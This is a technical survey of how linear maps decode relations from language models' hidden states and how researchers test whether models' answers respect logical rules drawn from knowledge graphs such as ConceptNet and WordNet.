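For some relations, a single linear map can approximately convert a subject's hidden state into a representation of its object. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a map for capital cities gave the same answer as the model for 88% of countries, but a map for chief executives did so for only 6% of companies. Later experiments suggest that these maps capture broad properties, such as a country, more than separate relations.

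Mapping subjects to objects is harder than the probes' task in the last section, which was to choose among a few labels. Given the hidden state of "France", the map for capitals has to produce a vector that the model would turn into "Paris" rather than any other word in its vocabulary.

### A fixed offset or a full map

The simplest proposal is that a relation adds the same vector r to every subject:

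o ≈ s + r

Here s is the subject's hidden state and o is the object's. The idea comes from arithmetic on older word vectors, such as those of word2vec. A more flexible proposal is an affine map:

o ≈ W s + b

Each relation has its own matrix W, which can stretch, rotate or discard parts of s, and its own vector b, which shifts the result. Geoffrey Hinton's original 1986 version had no b (*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, 2025).

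A fixed offset fails when several subjects share an object. If Paris + r and Lyon + r both equal France, Paris and Lyon must have the same vector. A small example shows how an affine map differs. Suppose each city's vector has two numbers, the first 1 for French cities and −1 for German ones, and the second 2 for capitals and −2 for other cities. Let France be (5, 1) and Germany (5, −1). The average offset from city to country is r = (5, 0). For the affine map, take b = (5, 0) and a W that turns (x, y) into (0, x). This map sends every French city to France and every German city to Germany.

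| City | s | s + r | Country nearest to s + r | W s + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 2) | (6, 2) | France | (5, 1), France |
| Lyon | (1, −2) | (6, −2) | Germany | (5, 1), France |
| Berlin | (−1, 2) | (4, 2) | France | (5, −1), Germany |
| Munich | (−1, −2) | (4, −2) | Germany | (5, −1), Germany |

The offset gets Lyon and Berlin wrong. No other offset gets all four cities right, because r would have to raise the second number by more than 2 to bring Lyon nearer to France and lower it by more than 2 to bring Berlin nearer to Germany. The affine map works because W discards whether a city is a capital. IsA links need this kind of map, since dogs, cats and many other subjects lead to "animal".

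An affine map still returns only one vector for each subject, so it can send both "dog" and "cat" to "animal" but can't send "animal" to both. This limit applies to the many ConceptNet relations that allow several objects per subject.

### Getting the map from the model's own slopes

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate W and b without training anything. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", s is the hidden state of the last token of "Miles Davis" at an early or middle layer, and o is the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model's computation from s to o is a function, o = F(s).

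The Jacobian J of this function is a table of slopes. Each entry tells how fast one number in o changes when one number in s changes slightly. Close to a known subject s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J (s − s₀) = J s + [F(s₀) − J s₀]

which has the form W s + b. For each relation, the researchers:

1. took eight subject–object pairs
2. computed J and F(s₀) − J s₀ for each pair, with the other seven pairs in the prompt as examples
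3. averaged the results to get W and b
4. multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J
5. applied the map to new subjects and let the model's output layer turn each result into a word.

The constant is necessary because slopes measured at one subject underestimate how much o changes between that subject and another. In the four relations checked, the actual change was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as the slope-based estimate.

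Their main score is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model rank the same word first. They used only subjects for which the model gave the correct object.

### Why eight examples can't determine a matrix

Each hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. Fitting W directly to subject–object pairs would give 4,096 equations per pair, one for each number in o. Eight pairs would give 32,768 equations, or one for every 512 entries in W.

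Many different matrices would therefore fit perfectly. If W fits all eight pairs, so does W + M for any matrix M with

M s₁ = M s₂ = … = M s₈ = 0

Eight vectors span at most 8 of the 4,096 dimensions, so M can do anything in the other 4,088. A new subject will usually lie partly in those dimensions, where the eight pairs don't determine the right answer. Collecting more pairs is rarely enough, because fitting W this way takes at least 4,096 of them and the largest relation that Hernandez and colleagues tested has 994.

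The Jacobian avoids this problem because a single example yields all 16.8 million slopes. It measures how the model would respond to a change in any direction, including directions in which the eight subjects do not differ. The slopes at those eight subjects may not hold for others, but Hernandez and colleagues found that their map was more faithful than either an ordinary regression on eight pairs or a fixed offset.

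### Which relations a map captures

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations with over 10,000 facts. Of the 26 factual relations, six came from Wikidata and the rest from an earlier dataset called CounterFact. They compiled the other 21 themselves, including eight about everyday knowledge. None came from ConceptNet or WordNet, although the relation between an object and its category resembles IsA, and the one between a task and its tool is roughly UsedFor in reverse. The table gives the scores on GPT-J for the everyday relations.

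| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Substance and its state of matter | 3 | 0.87 |
| Object and its category | 10 | 0.85 |
| Fruit and its outside colour | 9 | 0.78 |
| Fruit and its inside colour | 6 | 0.65 |
| Word and its sentiment | 3 | 0.63 |
| Job and its workplace | 24 | 0.55 |
| Task and the type of person who does it | 32 | 0.49 |
| Task and the tool that does it | 51 | 0.29 |

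Scores tend to fall as the number of possible answers rises, partly because a map with only three possible answers is often right by luck. The test sets are also small. Each trial had only about 10 fruits for testing the map from a fruit to its inside colour.

Almost half of the 47 relations scored above 0.60. Grammatical relations did best, with 0.98 for comparatives such as "bigger" and 0.95 for past tenses. The clearest failures were a person's mother (0.14), a person's father (0.07) and a company's chief executive (0.06). GPT-J named dozens of chief executives correctly, so it had the information. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the possible names are too numerous for the model to encode linearly at one layer, and that it uses a more complicated process over several layers.

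The failures also occur in a newer model. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on OLMo 3 7B for 28 relations about named things. Capitals again scored 0.88, while fathers and mothers scored 0.07 and chief executives 0.05.

They also found a way to predict these scores without using the relation. They put each subject into the prompt "___ is known for", used Jacobians from similar subjects to see which words its hidden state favoured, and noted how high the relation's correct answer ranked. Relations whose answers ranked high tended to have faithful maps, with a rank correlation of 0.74 on OLMo and between 0.43 and 0.74 across seven models. This makes sense if a map works best when the answer is something the subject is known for, which is more often true of a country's capital than of a person's father.

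The prediction fails when there are very few possible answers. For example, a map from first names to genders can do well even though no name is "known for" its gender, because only two answers are possible.

#### Problems with the score

Both studies compare only the first token of each answer, which can make a map look better than it is. In the relation from people to their universities, 29 of the 69 universities begin with "University", and OLMo gave that token as its answer for 54 of 91 people. A map that predicts "University" for all 91 people would agree with the model 54 times without identifying any university. Two relations, about presidents' birth years and election years, initially scored 1.00 because the model and the map both predicted a space. After a correction, they scored 0.74 and 0.79.

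Shared names also cause errors. For the actor Barry Sobel, the hidden state favoured words such as "Jewish" and "Israel", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to the rabbi Henry Sobel. The model receives only a name, without the separate identifier that Wikidata can give each man.

#### Reading a fact the model doesn't state

Where a map works, it can recover a fact that the model fails to give. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked GPT-J to complete the same sentence. The model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the relation's map to the hidden state of the last "England", the map ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues also found, using probes, that models can encode facts they fail to give.

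### Running the map backwards

A map for "is in the country of" turns cities into countries. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* inverts it to find the direction that stands for a concept such as "located in France":

v = W† (o − b)

W† is a pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that discards information. In the two-number example, it turns (x, y) into (y, 0). France minus b is (0, 1), so the direction for "located in France" is (1, 0). The direction for Germany is (−1, 0). To classify a city, the researcher takes the dot product of its vector with each direction and picks the country with the highest score. Lyon, at (1, −2), scores 1 for France and −1 for Germany.

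Real matrices shrink some directions almost to nothing rather than discarding them completely, and a full inverse would magnify any noise in those directions. The researchers therefore kept only the 192 strongest of the 4,096 directions. Accuracy peaked at about 200 directions.

They also averaged over all the tokens in the object's name and took its hidden state from before the last layer, so the method doesn't depend on a single token. On Llama 2 7B, the method classified subjects with 81% accuracy, against 73% for a linear classifier trained in the usual way. On GPT-J it scored 81% against 75%, but a separate count over all test examples found no reliable difference. These averages leave out relations where each object has only one subject, such as capitals, because testing the concept requires a second subject with the same object.

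The choice of examples for W had a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. Accuracy was 31% when the researchers calculated W from a single example with the same object as the concept, such as another French city, and 69% when the example came from a different country. They don't know why, but they suspect that the variety keeps the direction from becoming too specialised.

The method assumes that a correct answer reflects something in the subject's hidden state, but a correct answer can also be a guess based on the subject's name. For example, GPT-J outputs "Clint Eastwood" as the father of almost any invented person with the surname Eastwood.

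### Separate relations or shared properties?

A map that turns cities into countries may represent "is located in", or it may just find the country most closely connected with a word. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They scored the results against the correct objects rather than the model's answers.

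With the original 47 relations, most maps did best on their own subjects, but several scored above 0.7 on another relation's subjects. The researchers then built a set of 79 relations that overlapped more in meaning. The maps for the stereotypical gender of occupations, university degrees and personal traits each scored around 0.65 on all three relations. The map for occupations did better on traits than the map for traits did. The maps for relations with countries as objects were also largely interchangeable.

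Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract properties, such as gender or country, though not every property worked this way. The relations they had grouped under "age", for example, had nothing in common. Some of the overlap came from spelling. A map for the first letter of a word worked on superlatives, probably because "brightest" starts with the same token as "bright".

A linear map can match a knowledge graph's answers without capturing the relation, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses the graph as an answer key. If a map sends both "Tokyo" and "sushi" to "Japan", its success on cities doesn't show that the model represents location. Testers should also try the map on subjects that have a different relation to the same kind of object.

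Rohweder and colleagues ran a stricter test, comparing two relations with the same subjects and the same kind of answer. They chose 22 countries, such as Australia, whose capital is not the largest city and for which OLMo gave both cities correctly. The map for capitals got 12 right. With its b unchanged but W taken from the map for largest cities, it still got 12 capitals right. The reverse swap lowered the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. Using b alone gave no correct answers for either relation.

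In this test, b seems to determine which relation the map's output fits, while W contributes what the model associates with the subject. The evidence is weak because it comes from only 22 countries, and the map was correct for only half of them. A similar swap between athletes' sports and their positions gave much the same result, though those two relations are easier to tell apart because they have different kinds of answers.

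#### Squeezing 47 maps into one

If the maps share properties, it should be possible to store them more compactly than as 47 separate matrices of this size, which contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a single network to generate all the maps, and versions of it with fewer than a million numbers beat the Jacobian method's average of 0.41. However, the network learned from far more facts per relation than the Jacobian method's eight, so the comparison favours the network.

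On subjects outside its training data, the network averaged 0.42 on the 79 relations, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common answer. It could produce a good map for a new relation only when it had trained on one so similar that the two maps were practically interchangeable. The exception was arithmetic, where training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3" let it score 0.96 on additions and subtractions it had not trained on. Numbers lie on a regular scale, which may be why the network could interpolate between them. Everyday relations have no obvious scale like this.

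### Training a map instead

The Jacobian is slow to compute and describes the model only near a few examples. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, avoid it by training a linear probe to reproduce the model's own probabilities. They show the model a sentence, ask for its tense, and record the probabilities p of "past", "present" and "future". The probe gets only the hidden state h of the sentence without the question, and gives each answer y the probability

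q(y) = exp(w_y · h + b_y) / Σ exp(w_z · h + b_z)

where the sum runs over all the allowed answers z. Training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from p:

D = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

With three answers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the probe has only 12,291 parameters to fit, using about 8,000 training sentences. But it can't give any answer outside the list.

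The experiments test properties of sentences (language, tense, subjectivity and truth) rather than links in a knowledge graph, so they don't show how well the method would work on relations such as IsA or PartOf. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's agreement with the model's own answers, measured by F1, was 0.98 for language, 0.95 for tense, 0.94 for truth and 0.88 for subjectivity. The Jacobian method came close only for truth. That comparison isn't entirely fair because the Jacobian method needed a different prompt, which may have changed the models' answers.

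A probe can match a model's judgements even when those judgements are wrong. Llama's judgements of subjectivity were slightly less accurate than always giving the most common label, yet the probe reproduced them fairly well. A model that nearly always gives the same answer is also easy to imitate. Valer and colleagues found that the smaller Gemma 2 2B came close to doing this on subjectivity, so they don't count its result as evidence of a linear relation.

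Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, offer a theory of why linear maps might work. In their account, a subject's vector is a sum of vectors for its attributes:

s = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_R

One term might stand for a person's birthplace, another for their occupation and another for their native language. A small network then selects the term relevant to the question. The researchers prove that a one-layer transformer can store facts this way using vectors whose length grows only with R log N, where N is the number of subjects and R the number of relations.

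Small models trained on random facts about 4,096 invented subjects developed this structure. When a model was too small to hold all the facts, around 80% of its errors were answers for the right subject but a different relation. We'd expect this if the model had the subject's attributes but couldn't separate them.

They then looked for linear structure in five ordinary language models. For each relation, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a map to predict d, the vector for the object's first token in the model's unembedding matrix, directly from the subject:

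W s + b ≈ d

Hernandez and colleagues' maps instead predicted the last hidden state, which depends on the prompt. The new maps also used a compressed form of W, which in Llama 3.1 8B reduces the 16.8 million entries to about 4.2 million. The facts for one relation are still far too few to determine that many entries, so only the results on new subjects are informative.

The main set of facts came from the language model Claude, but Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, which matches Wikipedia sentences to Wikidata triples. In three models, the maps ranked the correct token first for 53% to 55% of new subjects, on facts that each model knew. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%. The maps worked best about three-quarters of the way through the layers.

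The theory doesn't fit easily with the swaps by Rohweder and colleagues. If each relation had its own term in the sum, a W for largest cities should be bad at finding capitals, but it did as well as the original W. The two relations may be too similar to tell apart this way, since a country's capital and its largest city are both prominent facts about it. Training a map of the newer kind for each relation and swapping their matrices would show whether the result depends on the Jacobian.

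## How are the graph's relations written as logic, and do models respect it?

Each triple in the graph records one fact, and logical rules let us derive more facts from the triples. If every beagle is a dog and every dog is an animal, then every beagle is an animal, even if nobody entered that link in the graph. Testers can therefore use rules to check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, as well as whether each one is right. In published tests, small and medium-sized models often broke such rules, although some of the failures came from how the researchers measured them.

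### From triples to rules

In logic, (dog, IsA, animal) becomes

∀x (Dog(x) → Animal(x))

or "for all x, if x is a dog, then x is an animal". Description logic, a family of languages for defining categories, leaves out the x:

Dog ⊑ Animal

The symbol ⊑ stands for subsumption, so "dog ⊑ animal" means that every dog is an animal. Subsumption arranges concepts in a hierarchy or lattice, which the next section compares with the geometry of a model's vectors.

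Other relations need a second variable. The triple (dog, HasA, tail) becomes

∀x (Dog(x) → ∃y (Tail(y) ∧ HasA(x, y)))

or "for every dog, there is a tail that it has". The description logic version is Dog ⊑ ∃HasA.Tail. Facts about named individuals are simpler, so Wikidata's (France, capital, Paris) is just capital(France, Paris).

Adding the word "every" is safe for dogs and animals but not for dogs and tails, because some dogs have none.

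### Five properties and where they fail

Relations differ in what they imply. In the table, R and S stand for relations, A and B for categories, ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not".

| Property | Rule | ConceptNet relation | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | R(x, y) → R(y, x) | LocatedNear | Lighthouses are near the sea, but most of the sea is not near a lighthouse |
| Transitivity | R(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → R(x, z) | PartOf | A finger is part of a violinist and the violinist is part of an orchestra, but the finger is not part of the orchestra |
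| Inverse | R(x, y) ↔ S(y, x) | PartOf and HasA | Cars have wheels, but many wheels are parts of bicycles |
| Disjointness | A(x) → ¬B(x) | DistinctFrom | Red and blue are distinct, but a flag can be both |
| Inheritance | IsA(x, y) ∧ R(y, z) → R(x, z) | CapableOf | Penguins are birds and birds can fly, but penguins can't |

The failures of symmetry and inverse come from moving between individuals and kinds. If this wheel is part of this car, then this car has this wheel. But "every car has a wheel" doesn't imply that every wheel is part of a car. The PartOf chain fails because "part" first means a piece of a body and then a member of a group.

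IsA is the safest relation for testing transitivity, because subsumption is transitive by definition. But ConceptNet's nodes can be ambiguous, so a chain of true IsA relations can still lead to a false conclusion. For example, a field mouse is a mouse, and a mouse is a computer accessory, but a field mouse is not a computer accessory.

### Strict rules, defaults and weights

Suppose a researcher writes three strict rules: every bird can fly, every penguin is a bird, and no penguin can fly. Together they imply that there are no penguins. If the graph includes a particular penguin, it contradicts the rules, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

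A default avoids this by allowing exceptions. Raymond Reiter's default logic, from 1980, writes the rule about birds as

Bird(x) : CanFly(x) / CanFly(x)

This means that if x is a bird, and nothing we know rules out its flying, we may conclude that it can fly. If we then learn that x is a penguin, we withdraw the conclusion. In ordinary logic, new facts never cancel an earlier conclusion.

A weighted rule adds a penalty for each violation. If "birds can fly" has a weight of 0.8, including a flightless bird in a set of answers adds 0.8 to that set's penalty. A program looks for the set with the lowest total penalty.

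| Kind of rule | Result for a penguin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A contradiction | A single exception breaks it |
| Default | It can't fly, if the graph records the exception | It gives wrong conclusions when an exception is missing |
| Weighted | It can't fly, at the cost of a penalty | The weights are hard to set, and small penalties can add up |

Under the open-world assumption, a missing link doesn't show that a poodle isn't a bird. The tester needs a disjointness rule that no dog is a bird. Since a poodle is a dog, it follows that a poodle is not a bird. Disjointness rules are therefore a good source of false statements about what things are, but they rarely help with what things can do, because rules about categories don't determine whether, for example, dogs swim.

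Defaults are also awkward in an incomplete graph, because they apply whenever the graph contains no contrary fact. If nobody has recorded that ostriches can't fly, the default implies that they can.

### Is IsA transitive for BERT?

Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested transitivity on WordNet senses. They sampled chains of three senses, such as humanoid, automaton and artifact, in which each is a kind of the next. They took each word's hidden state from BERT's last layer as it processed an example sentence from WordNet, then concatenated the two hidden states for each pair. They gave each test pair the label of the most similar pair in a labelled set, rather than training a probe.

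This method correctly labelled 72.6% of a set of pairs that was half IsA and half unrelated. It recognised 65.2% of the IsA pairs, so it must have rejected about 80% of the unrelated ones. The number of links between the two senses, up to four, made little difference.

In 666 test chains, the method accepted "A is a C" 82.4% of the time when it accepted both "A is a B" and "B is a C", compared with 66.2% across all chains. The three answers were clearly related, but full transitivity would require the first rate to be 100%.

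That relationship may have little to do with transitivity. Like a hypernym probe, the method could do better than chance just by detecting which words look specific and which look general. If it accepted "A is a B" because A looked specific and "B is a C" because C looked general, it would probably accept "A is a C" too. The researchers also didn't split the data by word, so memorising could have helped. But some of the violations may come from the nearest-neighbour method rather than from BERT.

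*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) measures consistency from a model's answers alone, without a probe. It covers relations of time, space and kinship. Suppose a model says that event A came before B, B before C, and C before A. At least one answer must change. The inconsistency score is

I = (fewest answers to reverse) / (N(N − 1)/2)

where N is the number of events and the denominator is the number of pairs. Here one of three answers must change, so I is 0.33. The score doesn't measure truth, since a model that put every event in history in reverse order would score a perfect 0.

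Models can also apply a rule too widely. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) trained BERT on artificial facts that included a symmetric relation. BERT then treated almost every relation as symmetric and completed the reversed form of its facts. The paper calls this test unfair because the training data gave no evidence that some relations are not symmetric. But when the data did include non-symmetric relations, BERT recognised only 14.85% of new facts of this kind as non-symmetric.

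### BeliefBank: testing answers against ConceptNet's rules

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, built 1,836 rules from ConceptNet. They chose 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", and collected their links for six relations, including IsA, HasA and CapableOf. They turned each link into a rule, so (dog, HasA, tail) became "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". They then removed the false rules by hand.

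They also needed rules about what things are not, so they treated categories directly under the same parent in ConceptNet or WordNet as disjoint, which gave 388 pairs. This is an approximation, because WordNet lists both "puppy" and "poodle" directly under "dog", and a puppy can be a poodle.

The researchers then put about 12,500 true-or-false statements about 85 animals and plants to Macaw, a question-answering model. They measured consistency as

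consistency = 1 − (rules broken) / (rules that apply)

A rule applies when the model accepts its "if" part. Macaw's consistency was 72.5%, and its F1 score was 69.3%. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but it also accepted false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom", and only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true.

Consistency is easy to misread on its own. A model that rejects every statement breaks no rules, because none of them apply. Accepting every statement also satisfies every rule like the one about tails, though it breaks every disjointness rule.

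Kassner and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, a program changed some of Macaw's answers to reduce a total penalty, which counted both broken rules and the changes themselves. This raised consistency to 96.0% and F1 to 85.8%. In the second, they added Macaw's earlier answers to new questions. Macaw answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the question included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Choosing the most relevant earlier answers raised consistency to 81.0% and F1 to 79.5%. Using both repairs gave the highest F1, 86.6%.

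Part of the gain in accuracy comes from how the test's labels were made. People labelled a starting set of facts about each animal or plant, and the researchers used the rules to derive the other labels. A program that enforces the same rules will tend to move Macaw's answers towards those labels, even where a rule has an exception.

### Repairing a contradiction

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to "a swallow is a bird" and 0.90 to "a swallow is a fish". No bird is a fish, so at least one answer must change. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, describe a system called ConCoRD that weighs each answer by its odds, p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the odds into a cost for changing an answer from true to false:

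cost = ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the bird and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the fish. There are four possible sets of answers:

| Swallow is a bird | Swallow is a fish | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | The penalty for breaking the rule |
| True | False | 2.20 |
| False | True | 2.94 |
| False | False | 5.14 |

If the rule is strict, the first set is impossible, and the remaining set with the lowest penalty rejects the fish answer. If the model had given the fish answer the higher probability, the same calculation would have rejected the bird answer. The repair guarantees consistent answers, but they are correct only if the model gives the true answer the higher probability.

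ConCoRD can break a rule, but doing so adds a penalty of −ln(1 − c), where c is the confidence assigned to the rule. If c is 0.80, the penalty is 1.61, which is less than 2.20, so ConCoRD keeps both statements. If c is 0.95, the penalty is 3.00, so it drops the statement about the fish. The result changes at a confidence of about 0.89. This example assumes that answers and rules have equal weight, whereas ConCoRD tunes the balance on separate questions.

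BeliefBank sets the penalty for giving up a statement to the model's confidence in it, multiplied by a constant. Using log-odds instead of confidence can change which statements are kept. Suppose keeping one statement at 0.95 means giving up two at 0.60. The two together outweigh the one when raw confidences are used (1.20 against 0.95), but not when log-odds are used (0.81 against 2.94).

Weak rules can also combine to overturn a correct answer. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but BeliefBank changed the answer because several rules gave weak evidence that an animal that catches mice and has a tail is a cat.

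ConCoRD doesn't need a prepared list of rules. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, finds the conflicts among the first model's answers. Mitchell and colleagues compared this with using BeliefBank's rules, again with Macaw:

| Rules used for the repair | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| BeliefBank's rules | 0.862 | 0.934 |
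| Rules found by the second model | 0.914 | 0.920 |

Macaw's starting scores are higher here than in BeliefBank, so only scores within the table can be safely compared. BeliefBank's rules gave slightly more consistent but less accurate answers. The higher consistency isn't surprising, since the researchers used those same rules to measure it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that finding and filtering rules may work better than rigidly following a fixed list.

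### Training a model to follow rules

A program that repairs answers leaves the model unchanged. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, instead trained models to give high probability to sets of answers that satisfy the rules. The rule "if A, then B" fails only when A is true and B is false. If the model treats the two answers as independent, the training loss is

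L = −ln[1 − p_A (1 − p_B)]

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the model gives to A and B. If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.2, L is 1.27. Training can reduce this by raising p_B or by lowering p_A, so it could remove a contradiction by making the model deny something true. To prevent this, one version of the method takes the truth of A from the database.

Calanzone and colleagues used logical rules to train Macaw on facts about seven animals and plants, then tested it on the 85 in BeliefBank. Consistency rose from 0.83 to 0.99, compared with 0.91 for ConCoRD, and F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.96. The rules helped most when facts were scarce. Ordinary training without the rules did about as well when it used three-quarters of the available training facts, with consistency of 0.98 and F1 of 0.97.

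Training on one rule can make a model worse at another. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B. Negation consistency is the share of cases where the model gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

| Rules used in training | F1 on facts | Implication consistency | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Negation only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implication only | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
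| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained only on implications performed almost perfectly except on negated statements, where it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Training on both the implication and negation rules fixed most of this but lowered the model's accuracy on facts.

The same study tested inheritance with ConceptNet by training Llama 2 7B on the properties of six broad categories, including "dog", "mammal" and "boat", and testing it on 432 narrower ones. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.72, and implication consistency from 0.63 to 0.80. However, the test included only properties that the narrower category shares with the broader one. It had no exceptions, such as penguins, which are birds but can't fly, so a model that assumed every property is inherited would get a perfect score.

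### Do larger models break more rules?

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 base models, which have learned only to predict text. The models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The facts came from Open English Wordnet and YAGO, a graph of facts about named entities.

The researchers gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "A Golden Retriever is a", and recorded the probability of a word such as "dog" coming next. Any one word may have a low probability because many others would also fit, so the researchers adjusted each probability for the number of plausible next words and treated the result as the probability that the statement is true.

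They then calculated the probability that each rule holds. A model passed if that probability was higher than it would be if every statement had a 50% chance of being true. The threshold is 3/4 for an implication, because only one of the four combinations of true and false breaks the rule. It is 7/8 for transitivity and 1/2 for rules that require exactly one of two statements to be true.

| Rule | Gemma 3 270M, % passed | Gemma 3 12B, % passed | Range over 12 models |
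|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 81.0 | 40.4 | 35.2–81.0 |
| Implication | 79.7 | 45.2 | 45.2–82.8 |
| Exactly one of a statement and its negation | 18.5 | 19.2 | 15.9–23.1 |
| Exactly one of two categories | 48.7 | 54.7 | 48.7–68.2 |
| Exactly one of two places | 18.5 | 23.8 | 9.1–31.5 |

Larger models generally did worse on transitivity and implication in all three families. Average probabilities for Gemma suggest why. For implications, the smallest model gave the narrower statement ("a Golden Retriever is a dog") 0.53 and the broader one ("a Golden Retriever is a mammal") 0.70. If we treat these averages as a single example, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.53 × 0.30 = 0.84, which is above 3/4. The 12-billion-parameter model gave 0.70 and 0.45, so the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.62, and the model fails because this is below 3/4.

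But people write that a Golden Retriever is a dog more often than they write that it is a mammal, so a model that predicts text well should prefer "dog". This preference doesn't mean the model would deny that a Golden Retriever is a mammal. Richardson and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Asking instruction-trained models yes-or-no questions would be a fairer test of the rule.

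The last two rows of the table also test something stricter than disjointness, which forbids a thing from belonging to both categories but allows it to belong to neither. The results for places also depended heavily on the adjustment. With a different one, the 12-billion-parameter model's score rose from roughly 20% to 59%. The scores on negation stayed low under every adjustment the researchers tried.

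### Using logic to search for a concept

Rules can also help researchers find a concept inside a model without using any labels. The idea is to search the hidden states for something that behaves as the concept should. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did this for truth, hoping to recover what a model represents as true even when its output is false. They:

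1. took yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and wrote each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No"
2. saved the model's hidden state for each version
3. subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and did the same for "No", so that a probe couldn't succeed by reading the last word
4. trained a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true.

In place of labels, the training used a loss based on logic:

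L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to both.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one answer, were 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues started the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of answers from a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall.

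The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two sides means "true", because swapping true and false everywhere leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy for whichever assignment scored higher. They note that "and" could in principle show which side means "true". "A and B" is true only when both parts are true, and swapping true and false breaks that rule.

In a 2023 post on LessWrong, Hänni generalized this method. A researcher lists some concepts, writes down the relations that should hold among them, and searches the model for features that satisfy those relations. For truth, the relations could include every rule of inference, such as that if A is true and A implies B, then B is true. Hänni also proposed searching for a model's preferences, and for quantities such as energy in models that predict physical systems. According to the post, the team had not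 yet run any of the new experiments.

#### Other features that satisfy the same rules

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss of Burns and colleagues doesn't single out truth. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question mentions a cat. Let p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

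L = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

so a probe for cats fits as well as a perfect probe for truth. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to express some of them, and training might favour truth anyway.

Their experiments suggest that the probes learn whatever stands out most. They asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of them identified the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes picked up her opinion instead of the review's. With a model trained to follow instructions, they had to repeat Alice's opinion several times in the prompt to get a similarly clear result.

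The logical loss may add little. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis in which a standard method that finds the main direction of variation between the "Yes" and "No" states was 97% to 98% as effective as using the logical loss.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distractions first. It sorts the hidden states into groups and normalises each group separately, so that a difference such as "Banana" against "Shed" stands out less. The method adds no new rule about truth, so it helps only with distractions that show up as separate groups.

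#### Would more rules help?

A knowledge graph could supply many rules besides negation, and these would exclude some false candidates. For example, the statements "a beagle is a dog", "a dog is an animal" and "a beagle is an animal" have eight combinations of true and false, all of which negation alone allows. Transitivity excludes the one in which the first two are true and the third is false. Richardson and colleagues measure how much a rule excludes in bits, and this rule excludes log₂(8/7) = 0.19 bits. That is very little, but a feature that follows randomly added words would break about one in eight such rules, so a few hundred rules would be enough to detect it.

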